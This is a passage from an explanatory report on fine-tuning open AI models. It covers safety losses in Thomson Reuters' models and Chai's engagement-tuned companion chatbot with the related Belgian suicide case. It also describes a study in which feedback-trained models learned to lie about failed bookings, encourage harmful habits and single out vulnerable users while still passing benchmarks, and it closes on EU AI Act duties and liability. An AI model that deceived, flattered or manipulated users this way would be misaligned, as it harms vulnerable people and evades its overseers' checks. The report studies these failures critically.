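| Political viewpoints | 450 | 97.8 | 72.4 | 93.8 |
| Harmful content and misuse | 4,190 | 93.4 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| Over-refusal | 450 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

Failures on unreliable information nearly doubled between Qwen3.5 and Thomson-Large. Oddly, the result for political viewpoints moved in the opposite direction from the neutrality score, which may be because the two tests reward different behavior. A model that avoids political topics could do well on the adversarial prompts, but under the constitution the model should engage with them. A company that wants "neutral" answers would have to decide whether that means avoiding politics or engaging with it before choosing a test.

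### Where the loss came from

Most of the damage to the large model happened during re-alignment. Snowdon-Large scored 17 points below Qwen3.5 on adversarial testing and 24.5 points below it on robustness. Later training recovered most of the loss on adversarial testing and about three-quarters of the loss on robustness.

In the laboratory's own check during re-alignment, refusals of plainly unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points. FriendliAI, which hosts a copy of the small model's card, gives similar figures for Snowdon-Small. Refusals fell from 98.5% to 97.8% under the new method and to 73.2% under plain abliteration. But the large model's losses were severe on the broader test, which also included disguised requests, invented facts and political prompts. The contrasting answers may have contributed, because the judge model discarded every rewrite that refused, so none of those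 machine-written pairs could teach the model when refusing was right.

The accuracy of legal research reports followed the same pattern. The share of claims with proper support was 0.85 for Qwen3.5, 0.71 for Snowdon-Large and 0.83 for Thomson-Large. Chen and colleagues describe the rise from 0.71 to 0.83 as one of the largest improvements, but it covers only the later stages. Thomson-Large's reports were more complete than those of Qwen3.5, the model Alibaba released, but slightly less accurate.

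The small model did much better than the large one. From Qwen3.6 to Thomson-Small, neutrality rose by 20 points, robustness rose by 7.6, and adversarial testing stayed almost unchanged. Re-alignment lowered its robustness score by only 1.4 points and its adversarial testing score by 1.5. The small model may have needed less correction because it began with a higher neutrality score, but it also differs from the large model in size, generation and some details of training. A team that tested this recipe on the small model first to save money would have had little reason to expect the large model's losses.

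### Who ran the adversarial tests

Thomson Reuters ran the tests itself with Promptfoo, a software tool for attacking and grading language models. GLM-5.2 wrote about two-thirds of the original prompts and judged each answer once. Nobody compared its verdicts with human judgements. The tests used a fixed list of prompts, which makes the comparison between models fair but leaves out attackers who adapt after each reply. The company also used Promptfoo to generate questions for RL, but kept the topics, rules and questions separate from those in the test.

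Kardos-Nyheim says a dedicated team of lawyers worked on bias, neutrality and toxic behaviour, with extensive testing by both people and software. The published adversarial scores come from the automated testing.

Chen and colleagues interpret the safety results more cautiously in the report's detailed section than near its start, and the cautious account fits the evidence better. Near the start, they write that the results ease a common concern about open-weight models. In the detailed section, they call Thomson-Large's performance strong but acknowledge that it remains below Qwen3.5's. They name unreliable information and harmful content as the main areas to improve, and warn against treating the results as a general safety certificate.

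### What a tenth of the budget would buy

Chen and colleagues argue that a wide range of institutions could follow their method. A firm with $4 million could pay for the computing. At the same hourly price, the final run for Thomson-Small would cost about $180,000. The constitution and NVIDIA's safety data are free.

People and evidence would be much harder to find. Kardos-Nyheim says that computing is not the main constraint. A tenth of the team would be three or four engineers. Thomson Reuters also had more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, decades of carefully labelled documents and its own search products, and it had most of these before the programme began. Its experts prepared more than 11,000 test items for 20 internal benchmarks, and experienced lawyers spent months writing grading criteria. A smaller firm might train a similar model but be unable to tell whether it had become worse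 at something important.

Such a firm would be tempted to copy re-alignment, the cheapest stage, which needs only about $1,000 of computing once the settings are known. But re-alignment also did the most harm on the large model. Part of the repair may be cheap too, since the two rounds of preference tuning together cost about $5,000. However, the published adversarial scores cover only Snowdon and the finished Thomson, so it isn't clear how much of the recovery came from preference tuning and how much from the far more expensive RL.

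A firm could also skip re-alignment and download a Snowdon model, which the laboratory has released under a permissive licence. The Hugging Face page for *Snowdon1.0-Large*, from the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab, had an empty model card, so a downloader would have found no warning there about lost safety. If the retailer tuned that model and ran the before-and-after check against it, the check could show no regression, because the loss happened before the download. To detect the loss, the retailer would also have to test the original Qwen3.5 model.

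## Chai: a companion chatbot tuned on user engagement

Chai Research runs Chai, a popular app where people chat with characters such as a friend, a mentor or somebody from a novel, many of them created by other users. The company has about 15 staff and more than $100 million in yearly revenue, according to its own press release, *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026). While Thomson Reuters paid experts to correct its model's answers, Chai Research judged its chatbot's answers by what users did next, information that costs nothing to collect.

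### How users' reactions became labels

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They started from a version of GPT-J tuned on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had produced bland replies. GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI.

They then labelled the chatbot's past replies 1 (engaging) or 0 (not engaging), and tried three signals:

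| Signal | A reply gets a 1 if |
|---|---|
| Continuation | The user sends at least a set number of further messages, such as two |
| Retry | The user doesn't press the button for a different reply |
| Stars | The user gives it at least a set number of stars out of four |

The app asks users for a star rating on only 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings are the full four stars. The other two signals cover every reply, and the company used them to build a dataset of 50 million partial conversations.

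A reward model learned to predict the label. It was a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and in its final form it read the last 256 tokens of the conversation. Whenever a user sent a message, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted chance of a 1:

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in\{r_1,\dots,r_4\}}P(y=1\mid r,\ \text{conversation})$$

This technique, best-of-N selection, leaves GPT-J's weights unchanged, so it isn't preference tuning in the strict sense. Irvine and colleagues present it as a first step towards RL with the same reward.

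### The live tests

The team tested each reward model on real users. In the short tests, they randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without the reward model and compared average conversation length over at least 12 hours. In the long tests, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days and measured retention, the share who used the app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. One 30-day test compared three labels, and the table shows the change in retention relative to no reward model.

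| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retries | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase raises that to 13. The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, but each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the evidence for that difference is only moderate.

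The abstract reports a gain in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the results is 54%. About 17 percentage points of that came from switching to a different tuned version of GPT-J.

The average also leaves out every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would make it unstable. On one day in October 2022, about 6,400 of the app's 531,044 conversations (1.2%) had passed 500 messages, and about 530 (0.1%) had passed 5,000. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but it removes the most absorbed users from the main measure of success in the short tests.

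### Two replies to the same message

In an invented example, a user writes at one in the morning that she has quarrelled with her sister and that only the chatbot understands her. Reply A is "I'll always understand you. Tell me everything she said." Reply B is "That sounds painful. Get some sleep, and ring her tomorrow."

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she sends two more messages | 0.90 | 0.50 |
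| Chance that she doesn't ask for a different reply | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Engagement reward (the product of the two) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Benefit to her, as a sensible friend might rate it | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The engagement reward is higher for A, but the friend prefers B. In a weighted average of the two scores, B would win only if the company gave the friend's rating more than about 45% of the weight.

If she takes B's advice and goes to bed, the conversation ends and B gets a 0, the same label as a reply so dull that she closed the app. Choosing among several candidate replies with a reward model trained on these labels magnifies the error. Suppose GPT-J writes replies like A and B equally often. Without a reward model, half of such users would get B. With four candidates, they would get B only if all four were like B, which happens one time in 16. With 16 candidates, they would get B one time in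 65,536. Irvine and colleagues also tried 16 candidates, and conversations grew longer still.

The retailer from the earlier sections could collect the same labels from its support logs, but it would be foolish to reward replies that keep the conversation going, because customers leave once their problem is solved.

### The death of a Belgian user

In 2023 the newspaper La Libre reported that a Belgian father in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a Chai character called Eliza. He had become very anxious about climate change.

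La Libre read the conversations, so their content is fairly well documented. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning and seemed to deepen his worries. The chatbot told him that he loved it more than his wife. When he shared suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him.

The claim that the chatbot caused his death is an allegation. His widow said he would still be alive without it, and his psychiatrist agreed, but his widow had also been worried about his mental state before the conversations became intense. Neither Belga nor Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) mentions a finding by a court or an inquest. It is also unknown whether an engagement reward selected the replies he received. Chai's founders told Vice that they had tuned the model repeatedly and used RL from human feedback. One of them said it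 would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai itself had worked to make it "more emotional, fun and engaging."

The company responded by adding a message that directs people to crisis services when they mention suicide. Vice's reporters tested the app after the change and still got harmful answers about suicide when they asked for them. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) found in a separate test that the same technology could encourage suicide.

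### What Chai says about safety

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes the precautions the company was taking later that year. Before a new character goes live, software runs it through thousands of past conversations, and a classifier rejects it if its replies look unsafe. Chai also logs all conversations and reviews some of them. The company measured the effect by the share of words in users' conversations that appear on a list covering hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The share fell after major updates, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the model is safe to deploy. That conclusion goes much too far, because the measure misses replies that contain no listed word, such as Reply A or a promise to stay with a lonely user forever.

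Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later questioned Chai and three competitors about their practices from July to September 2025. Its report, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, confirms that Chai tuned its models on users' conversation histories. Chai said it removed harmful material beforehand and penalised toxic output during tuning. It reported 6.5 trust and safety staff, including contractors and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on this work.

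The report is inconsistent about Chai's crisis support. It lists Chai among three companies that detected self-harm in messages but did not direct users to help. Elsewhere it records Chai's statement that a separate model responded to such messages with "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". The regulator did not test the companies' answers, so it is unclear what Chai would have shown a user in crisis more than two years after announcing its crisis message.

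Chai has since announced further changes. Its *Safety Center* describes age checks by selfie or identity document, real-time scanning of every message for self-harm, and referrals to crisis services. The July 2026 press release adds that staff try to break the safety system before each round of improvements. Neither source gives a failure rate.

The commercial aim has not changed. The same press release describes Chai as "designed to be the most engaging social AI", and eSafety's *Chai AI*, a guide to the app, warns that characters may message offline users to ask them to come back. Penalising toxic output may well prevent some harm, but it would not change the ranking of replies A and B, because both are polite.

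### Training on thumbs-up from vulnerable users

Chai's tests did not measure the effect on users' welfare. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users, which let them make some users vulnerable on purpose.

The researchers started from the chat version of Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the replies. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations before starting the next round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits live products because it learns from single replies marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs two answers to the same message.

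| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A user hints at a political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

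The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths. The team therefore repeated that test with a mixed population, in which only some users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when these users were just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from background information at the start of each conversation. It encouraged their habits while giving everybody else appropriate advice. The background often implied that these users were gullible, but the result was the same without that cue.

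A company would struggle to notice this. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model harms all of them and nobody else, 98% of conversations look fine. A tester who reads 30 random conversations has a 55% chance of seeing no vulnerable users ($0.98^{30}\approx0.55$). With 2% vulnerable users, the trained model also scored about the same as the starting model on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The before-and-after check with HEx-PHI and XSTest would probably miss the change too, because its requests don't include information about who is asking.

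The obvious remedies helped only partly. Adding public safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, which could make a company more confident in a model that was still harmful. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking test, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking.

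The booking test is the closest to the retailer's chatbot. If a refund fails but the chatbot says it went through, the customer may well press thumbs-up and find out a week later. The retailer could avoid much of the effect of these mistaken ratings by taking its labels from the order system, which records whether the money was sent.

The study's main weakness is that language models played the users. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that the result requires only a small minority of real people to reward bad behaviour. A companion app with millions of users seems likely to have such a minority, but we can't tell from the experiment how fast or how strongly the effect would develop there.

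### Later work on live products

More recent projects have trained on real users' reactions at a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of social chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all built from Llama 3.1. Seven of eight new models raised engagement in week-long live tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Instruction violations also fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so training for engagement doesn't have to make a model worse at following instructions.

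*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "Love" reactions. The model received more of them in a live test with at least a million prompts per version. But the most strongly trained version began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people react warmly to an affectionate goodbye. Training on Chai's continuation label would discourage that habit, so how a model's behavior is distorted depends on which signal the company rewards.

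### Rules that now cover companion apps

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes apply to companion chatbots, and the last of them took effect on 9 March 2026. Together with earlier codes and standards, they require age checks on the riskiest features, regular testing, risk assessments and ways to report problems. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach. The rules have already led Chai to end free access in Australia and a competitor, Chub AI, to withdraw from the country after the regulator, eSafety, approached it.

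App stores can act faster than a court. In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a companion app with 11 million monthly users, after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Company documents showed that people spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Apple cited sexual content, not the time people spent on the app, as its reason for removing it.

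The Australian requirements that eSafety lists also concern what a chatbot may produce and who may see it, so an adults-only app could comply and still train its model to choose reply A.

### Whether engagement tracks usefulness

Chai could reply that adults return to an app because they get something from it. Entertainment is a benefit, and a lonely person may be better off with a chatbot than with nobody. Results from Irvine and colleagues give this some support. Avoiding replies that users rejected increased retention more than prolonging conversations did, which suggests that people return for quality and not just because the chatbot keeps them talking.

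A second Chai experiment, reported in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), gives mixed support. The team gave groups of new users different versions of GPT-J and used a classifier to score the replies for toxic language. Retention is relative to the first model.

| Model | Safety score | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on novels | 50.5% | Baseline |
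| Further tuned on safer novels | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then tuned on users' suggested replies, safe ones only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Tuned on all suggested replies instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a safety filter in the app | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The filter improved both safety and retention, so the two don't always conflict. But the model trained on all suggestions kept more users than the one trained only on safe suggestions. The classifier measures offensive language, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether users were better off.

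Retention can't show whether an engaging chatbot is also useful, because people also return to things they regret. The Belgian widow compared her husband's use of the chatbot to a drug. To test this, a company would have to randomly assign users to versions whose reward favours engagement more or less strongly, then measure their sleep, loneliness and time with friends over several months. It could also ask users a week after a long conversation whether they were glad they had it. It would need to include people who had left the app and report results for the heaviest users separately. If engagement is a good measure of usefulness, the versions that keep more users should also leave them better off.

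Parts of such a study already exist. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked for four weeks to versions of a Llama model that ranged from cold to very warm. The researchers limited conversations to five to ten minutes each weekday, which makes the versions easy to compare but rules out the heavy use that an engagement reward might cause. The trial is also small for detecting harm to a minority of users. If 2% of users were vulnerable, about eight of them would have talked to each of the five versions, while each group in Chai's retention tests, with at least 10,000 users, would have included at least 200.

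## The European Union's one-third rule and who answers for a tuned model

The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider. A provider is an organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. General-purpose AI models, such as Llama, Qwen and Kimi, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify when a company that tunes such a model becomes a provider too.

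Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream company becomes the provider of a modified model only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is tuning that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations its training took. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

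Upstream developers don't always publish that figure. If a company can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, a fallback applies:

| Starting model | Fallback line |
|---|---|
| Has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Other general-purpose model | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Three weeks after that date, its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

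Hiring somebody else to do the tuning doesn't necessarily shift the responsibility. If an agency develops a general-purpose model for a client and the client puts it on the market, the client is the provider. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house may not help either. The Commission counts internal use if it is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights. If an upstream developer's licence clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product there becomes the provider, even if it hasn't tuned the model.

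### The sum for a support chatbot

For large language models in which every parameter works on every token, the Commission suggests this estimate of training compute:

$$C\approx 6\times P\times D$$

$C$ is the number of operations, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. In a mixture-of-experts model, $P$ should be the number of active parameters, since the others aren't used for that token.

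The retailer's starting model, Llama 3 8B, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta says it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The original training therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³, operations, which puts the one-third threshold at 2.4 × 10²³. The retailer makes three passes over 5,000 conversations of at most 1,024 tokens each, so it trains on at most about 15.4 million tokens and uses at most about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The run would have to be about 325,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

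$P$ is the same in both calculations, so it cancels. For SFT and continued pretraining, the rule therefore depends on whether the company trains on more than a third as many tokens as the upstream developer did. The retailer would need 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. RL is harder to estimate this way because the model also generates long attempts and the company may discard some of them.

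### Estimates for Thomson and Harvey

The Commission's other method starts from the hardware:

$$C=N\times L\times H\times U$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ a chip's peak speed and $U$ the share of that speed the training achieves. Thomson Reuters published the chip time for Thomson-Large, but the comparison with Qwen3.5 needs several assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
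|---|---|---|
| Chip time, $N\times L$ | 87,842 GPU-hours, or 316 million seconds | Published |
| Peak speed of a B200 chip | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | Assumes 16-bit arithmetic |
| Utilisation | 50% | The rate in the Commission's own examples |
| Qwen3.5's active parameters | 17 billion | Assumed from the "A17B" in its full name |
| Qwen3.5's training tokens | 36 trillion | Assumed; two models in the Commission's examples used this many |

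On these figures, the Thomson-Large run took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, just under 10% of the roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ used in Qwen3.5's original training. That is well below the one-third threshold, and it would remain below it even with perfect utilisation. At 50% utilisation, Thomson Reuters would have crossed the threshold only if Alibaba had trained Qwen3.5 on fewer than about 10.5 trillion tokens.

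Thomson-Small comes closer to the one-third threshold. Its final run took about 35,000 GPU-hours, judging by the estimated cost of $180,000. If its starting model has 3 billion active parameters and was also trained on 36 trillion tokens, the run used about 22% of the starting model's training compute. With faster 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, that share would double and put the company over the threshold.

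The two methods can give very different results. Continued pretraining of Thomson-Large used 200 billion tokens. If each token was used once, the first formula gives 2.0 × 10²² operations for this stage, while the hardware formula gives 1.5 × 10²³, about seven times as many. This is probably because the chips ran at far less than 50% of their peak speed, which is common with large mixture-of-experts models. The Commission asks companies for an estimate that they judge accurate to within 30%, so a company near the threshold would have to measure its utilisation instead of assuming 50%.

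The fallback threshold could reverse the result. If Thomson Reuters could neither learn nor estimate Qwen3.5's compute, and Qwen3.5 had no systemic risk, the threshold would fall from about 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², a tenth of the run's estimated compute. Even if utilisation was only 7% throughout, the run would still be slightly over the threshold, unless the company could exclude much of the RL compute. A model that qualifies for either category because of its compute has used at least 10²³ or 10²⁵ operations respectively, so the fallback is never higher than a third of the model's actual compute. A company near the threshold therefore has good reason to ask its upstream developer for that figure.

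Harvey's fallback threshold depends on whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 is legally classed as having systemic risk. Under the same assumptions about speed and utilisation, about 150 chips running for 60 days perform roughly 8.7 × 10²³ operations. That is about a quarter of the threshold if Kimi K3 has systemic risk and 26 times the threshold if it doesn't. If Harvey knew Kimi K3's actual training compute, it wouldn't need the fallback.

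### Cursor's published split

According to Cursor's published split of computation, the company used three times as much on Composer 2 as went into the Kimi base, which is nine times the one-third threshold. For Composer 2.5, it is 17 times the threshold. Neither comparison requires an estimate of chip speed.

Some of that computation may not count. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, and generating attempts during RL arguably doesn't. But generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on it. If Cursor trained once on every token that Composer 2 generated, leaving out generation would remove only a quarter of the RL total. To fall below the threshold, Cursor would have had to generate about 24 tokens for every one it trained on. The split could also be misleading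 if Cursor measured chip time instead of operations, because chips often run less efficiently during generation.

Cursor might also argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, report that the Commission's preliminary approach treated models that can only write code as narrow. They object that code runs hospitals, banks and cars, so a model that writes it can affect almost any field. The final guidelines count code as text and don't list coding among their examples of narrow models, which weakens this defence. If Cursor offered Composer 2 in the EU, then by its own figures it was probably a provider.

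Cursor may also have been the provider of a model with systemic risk. The draft guidelines explicitly covered modifications that take the combined compute past 10²⁵ operations. The section on downstream companies in the final guidelines omits this rule, but under the annex, providers should count the compute used to train any existing weights they build on. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on more than about 13 trillion tokens, the total for Composer 2 exceeds 10²⁵. Under that reading of the annex, Cursor would then have had to notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risks. Its technical report contains no safety test.

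### What a new provider has to do

The ordinary duties mostly concern paperwork. A company that crosses the line must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results;
- give information to other companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it has no base there.

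For a tuned model, the documentation needs to cover only the modification. The copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data used for that modification. Thomson Reuters, for instance, would have to summarise its own legal documents but not Qwen's training data.

Safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the starting model has systemic risk, a company whose tuning crosses the one-third threshold takes on all of these duties for its version.

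An upstream developer's documentation would help the retailer most, but the retailer may never receive it. A provider doesn't have to give documentation to the companies that build on its model if it releases a model without systemic risk under a free and open-source licence, along with the weights and basic information about the model's design and use. The provider must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but the retailer couldn't learn from either how well the model's refusals survive tuning.

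### Why the Commission set the line so high

The Commission's first reason is that a changed product isn't always a new one. EU product rules already distinguish major overhauls from minor alterations, and the Commission wanted the same distinction for models. In its answers to common questions, it adds that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

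It uses a fraction of the original compute instead of a fixed amount to treat models of different sizes fairly. Training on the same 200 billion tokens takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Under a fixed limit, two companies with identical data could have different duties because one had chosen a larger starting model.

The Commission also expects a modification on this scale to use a lot of new data, which justifies the duties on copyright and disclosure. If the starting model has systemic risk, the upstream developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of so large a change. The Commission acknowledges that few companies reach the threshold now, and describes the test as preparation for a time when tuning uses more compute.

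Compute is a sensible basis for a documentation rule because a company can easily estimate it before training and it doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. The retailer can work out in five minutes that the rule doesn't apply.

### Small runs with large effects

The amount of compute used to tune a model is a poor guide to the effect on its safety, as Thomson shows most clearly. Re-alignment caused most of the drop in the large model's safety scores but used only about 0.02% of Qwen3.5's estimated training compute. In the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, tuning a small Gemma model on 1,000 harmless examples more than doubled the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled.

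Compute can also be a misleading measure of capabilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques for improving a finished model. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Hacker and Holweg would therefore keep the one-third line and add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. Before release, a company would assess how its modified model could fail and how badly. If the scan showed a major new risk, the company would become a provider however little compute it had used. In their example, an organisation tunes a powerful model on hate speech. Under the compute test on its own, neither that organisation nor the upstream developer would have to examine the resulting hate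 bot.

The second test would catch that case, but it could easily miss the retailer's. Hacker and Holweg write that well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns. A manager who scanned the retailer's chat logs would find only parcels and returns, yet the experiments on Alpaca and Dolly showed that similar harmless data can weaken refusals. A scan would find the problem only if it included tests of the model before and after tuning. Hacker and Holweg recognise that small runs can have unexpected effects and recommend testing both versions, but their quick examples rely heavily on the data's content.

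Another approach is to measure the change in behaviour directly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. Simpler measures, such as compute and the amount of data, could replace the full comparison once experiments had shown how well they predict its results. They leave the threshold to policymakers, who would find it difficult to set because successful tuning is supposed to change behaviour. A chatbot that has learned a company's returns policy may differ from its starting model on thousands of questions without being any less safe.

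Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. If the Commission replaced one third with one millionth, the retailer would be right at the threshold. If it crossed, it would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but it wouldn't have to compare refusals before and after tuning, because Llama 3 8B is far too small for the safety duties to apply. For most tuned models, the gap is due as much to the limits of the Act's duties for providers as to its definition of a provider.

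### Names and uses

Hacker and Holweg argue that a company should also become a provider if it puts its own name on somebody else's model, however little compute it used for tuning, because it is relying on customers' trust in that name. Thomson Reuters would then be a provider because it called its model Thomson. Harvey and Cursor, which invented the names Tenet and Composer, would be providers only if their tuning exceeded the compute threshold. The argument builds on a rule that the Act applies only to high-risk systems, and the Commission's guidelines don't extend that rule to tuned models.

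The rules for high-risk systems do more to protect people from the uses of a tuned model. They cover AI systems, meaning whole products, in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. A provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. A company becomes the provider if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
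- substantially modifies such a system;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

None of these depends on compute. If the retailer's personnel department starts using the support model to rank job applicants, the retailer has changed the model's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it trains nothing further. Hacker and Holweg apply the same reasoning to a personnel department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT and checks the results by hand. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns companies to anticipate when a new use will trigger new duties.

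A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A small tuning run can therefore qualify. A company that retrains regularly can avoid a new assessment each time if the provider planned and assessed the changes in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that providers can do this for fine-tuning, because they know of no technique that can set reliable limits on how much a model's behaviour will change.

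Companies have more time to prepare than the original Act allowed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The lawyer Pearce notes that the amendment does not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

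The support chatbot is probably not high-risk. The retailer is the provider of an AI system because it builds the model into a product, but its duties are light. The main one is to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine.

### Who pays when a tuned model causes harm

Liability law determines who must compensate a person after something goes wrong. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A later substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Liability is strict, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

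The directive treats software developers as manufacturers. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) gives software updates and an AI system's continuous learning as possible examples of such modifications. A company that tunes a model could therefore be liable as the manufacturer of its own product or as the modifier of someone else's.

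Staying below the one-third line gives no protection from such a claim, because the Commission's guidelines expressly exclude liability from their scope. Hacker and Holweg want a single definition, so that a new provider under the AI Act would also be a new manufacturer under the directive. They acknowledge that the EU's general product safety rules offer another definition, under which the test is whether an unforeseen change created a new hazard or raised the level of risk. A tuning run that cost a few dollars and removed a model's refusals might well meet that test.

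The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. If the chatbot tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe and the heater burns down a kitchen, the customer may have a claim. If the chatbot invents a criminal record for a customer, or treats some customers worse because of their ethnicity, the directive doesn't apply, and the victim must rely on national law, which generally requires companies to take reasonable care. In 2013, Germany's highest civil court held that Google had to act once it knew that its autocomplete suggestions were defaming people, even though software had produced them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to hold companies that tune models to a similar standard.

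A court may also have to divide responsibility between the upstream developer and the tuner. Hacker and Holweg propose testing both models:

| Harmful output appears in | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The tuned model only | The company that tuned it |
| The starting model too | The upstream developer |
| Both, but tuning made it worse | Possibly both, for the full damage |

The before-and-after check can therefore serve as evidence too. If the retailer has kept the starting model and the results, it can show whether a dangerous answer was already there before tuning. The results could also be used against it, for example if it saw the tuned model answer 22 harmful requests that the starting model had not, and released the chatbot anyway. Avoiding the check for this reason would be unwise, because anyone can download the same starting model and run the comparison later, and a company that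 skipped an afternoon's testing may struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

The proposed division also does not fit some cases. A court could blame the tuner for a fault that the starting model shared if the upstream developer had warned in its model card that tuning weakens refusals, or if the tuner had chosen a plainly unsuitable model.

### California, New York and Illinois

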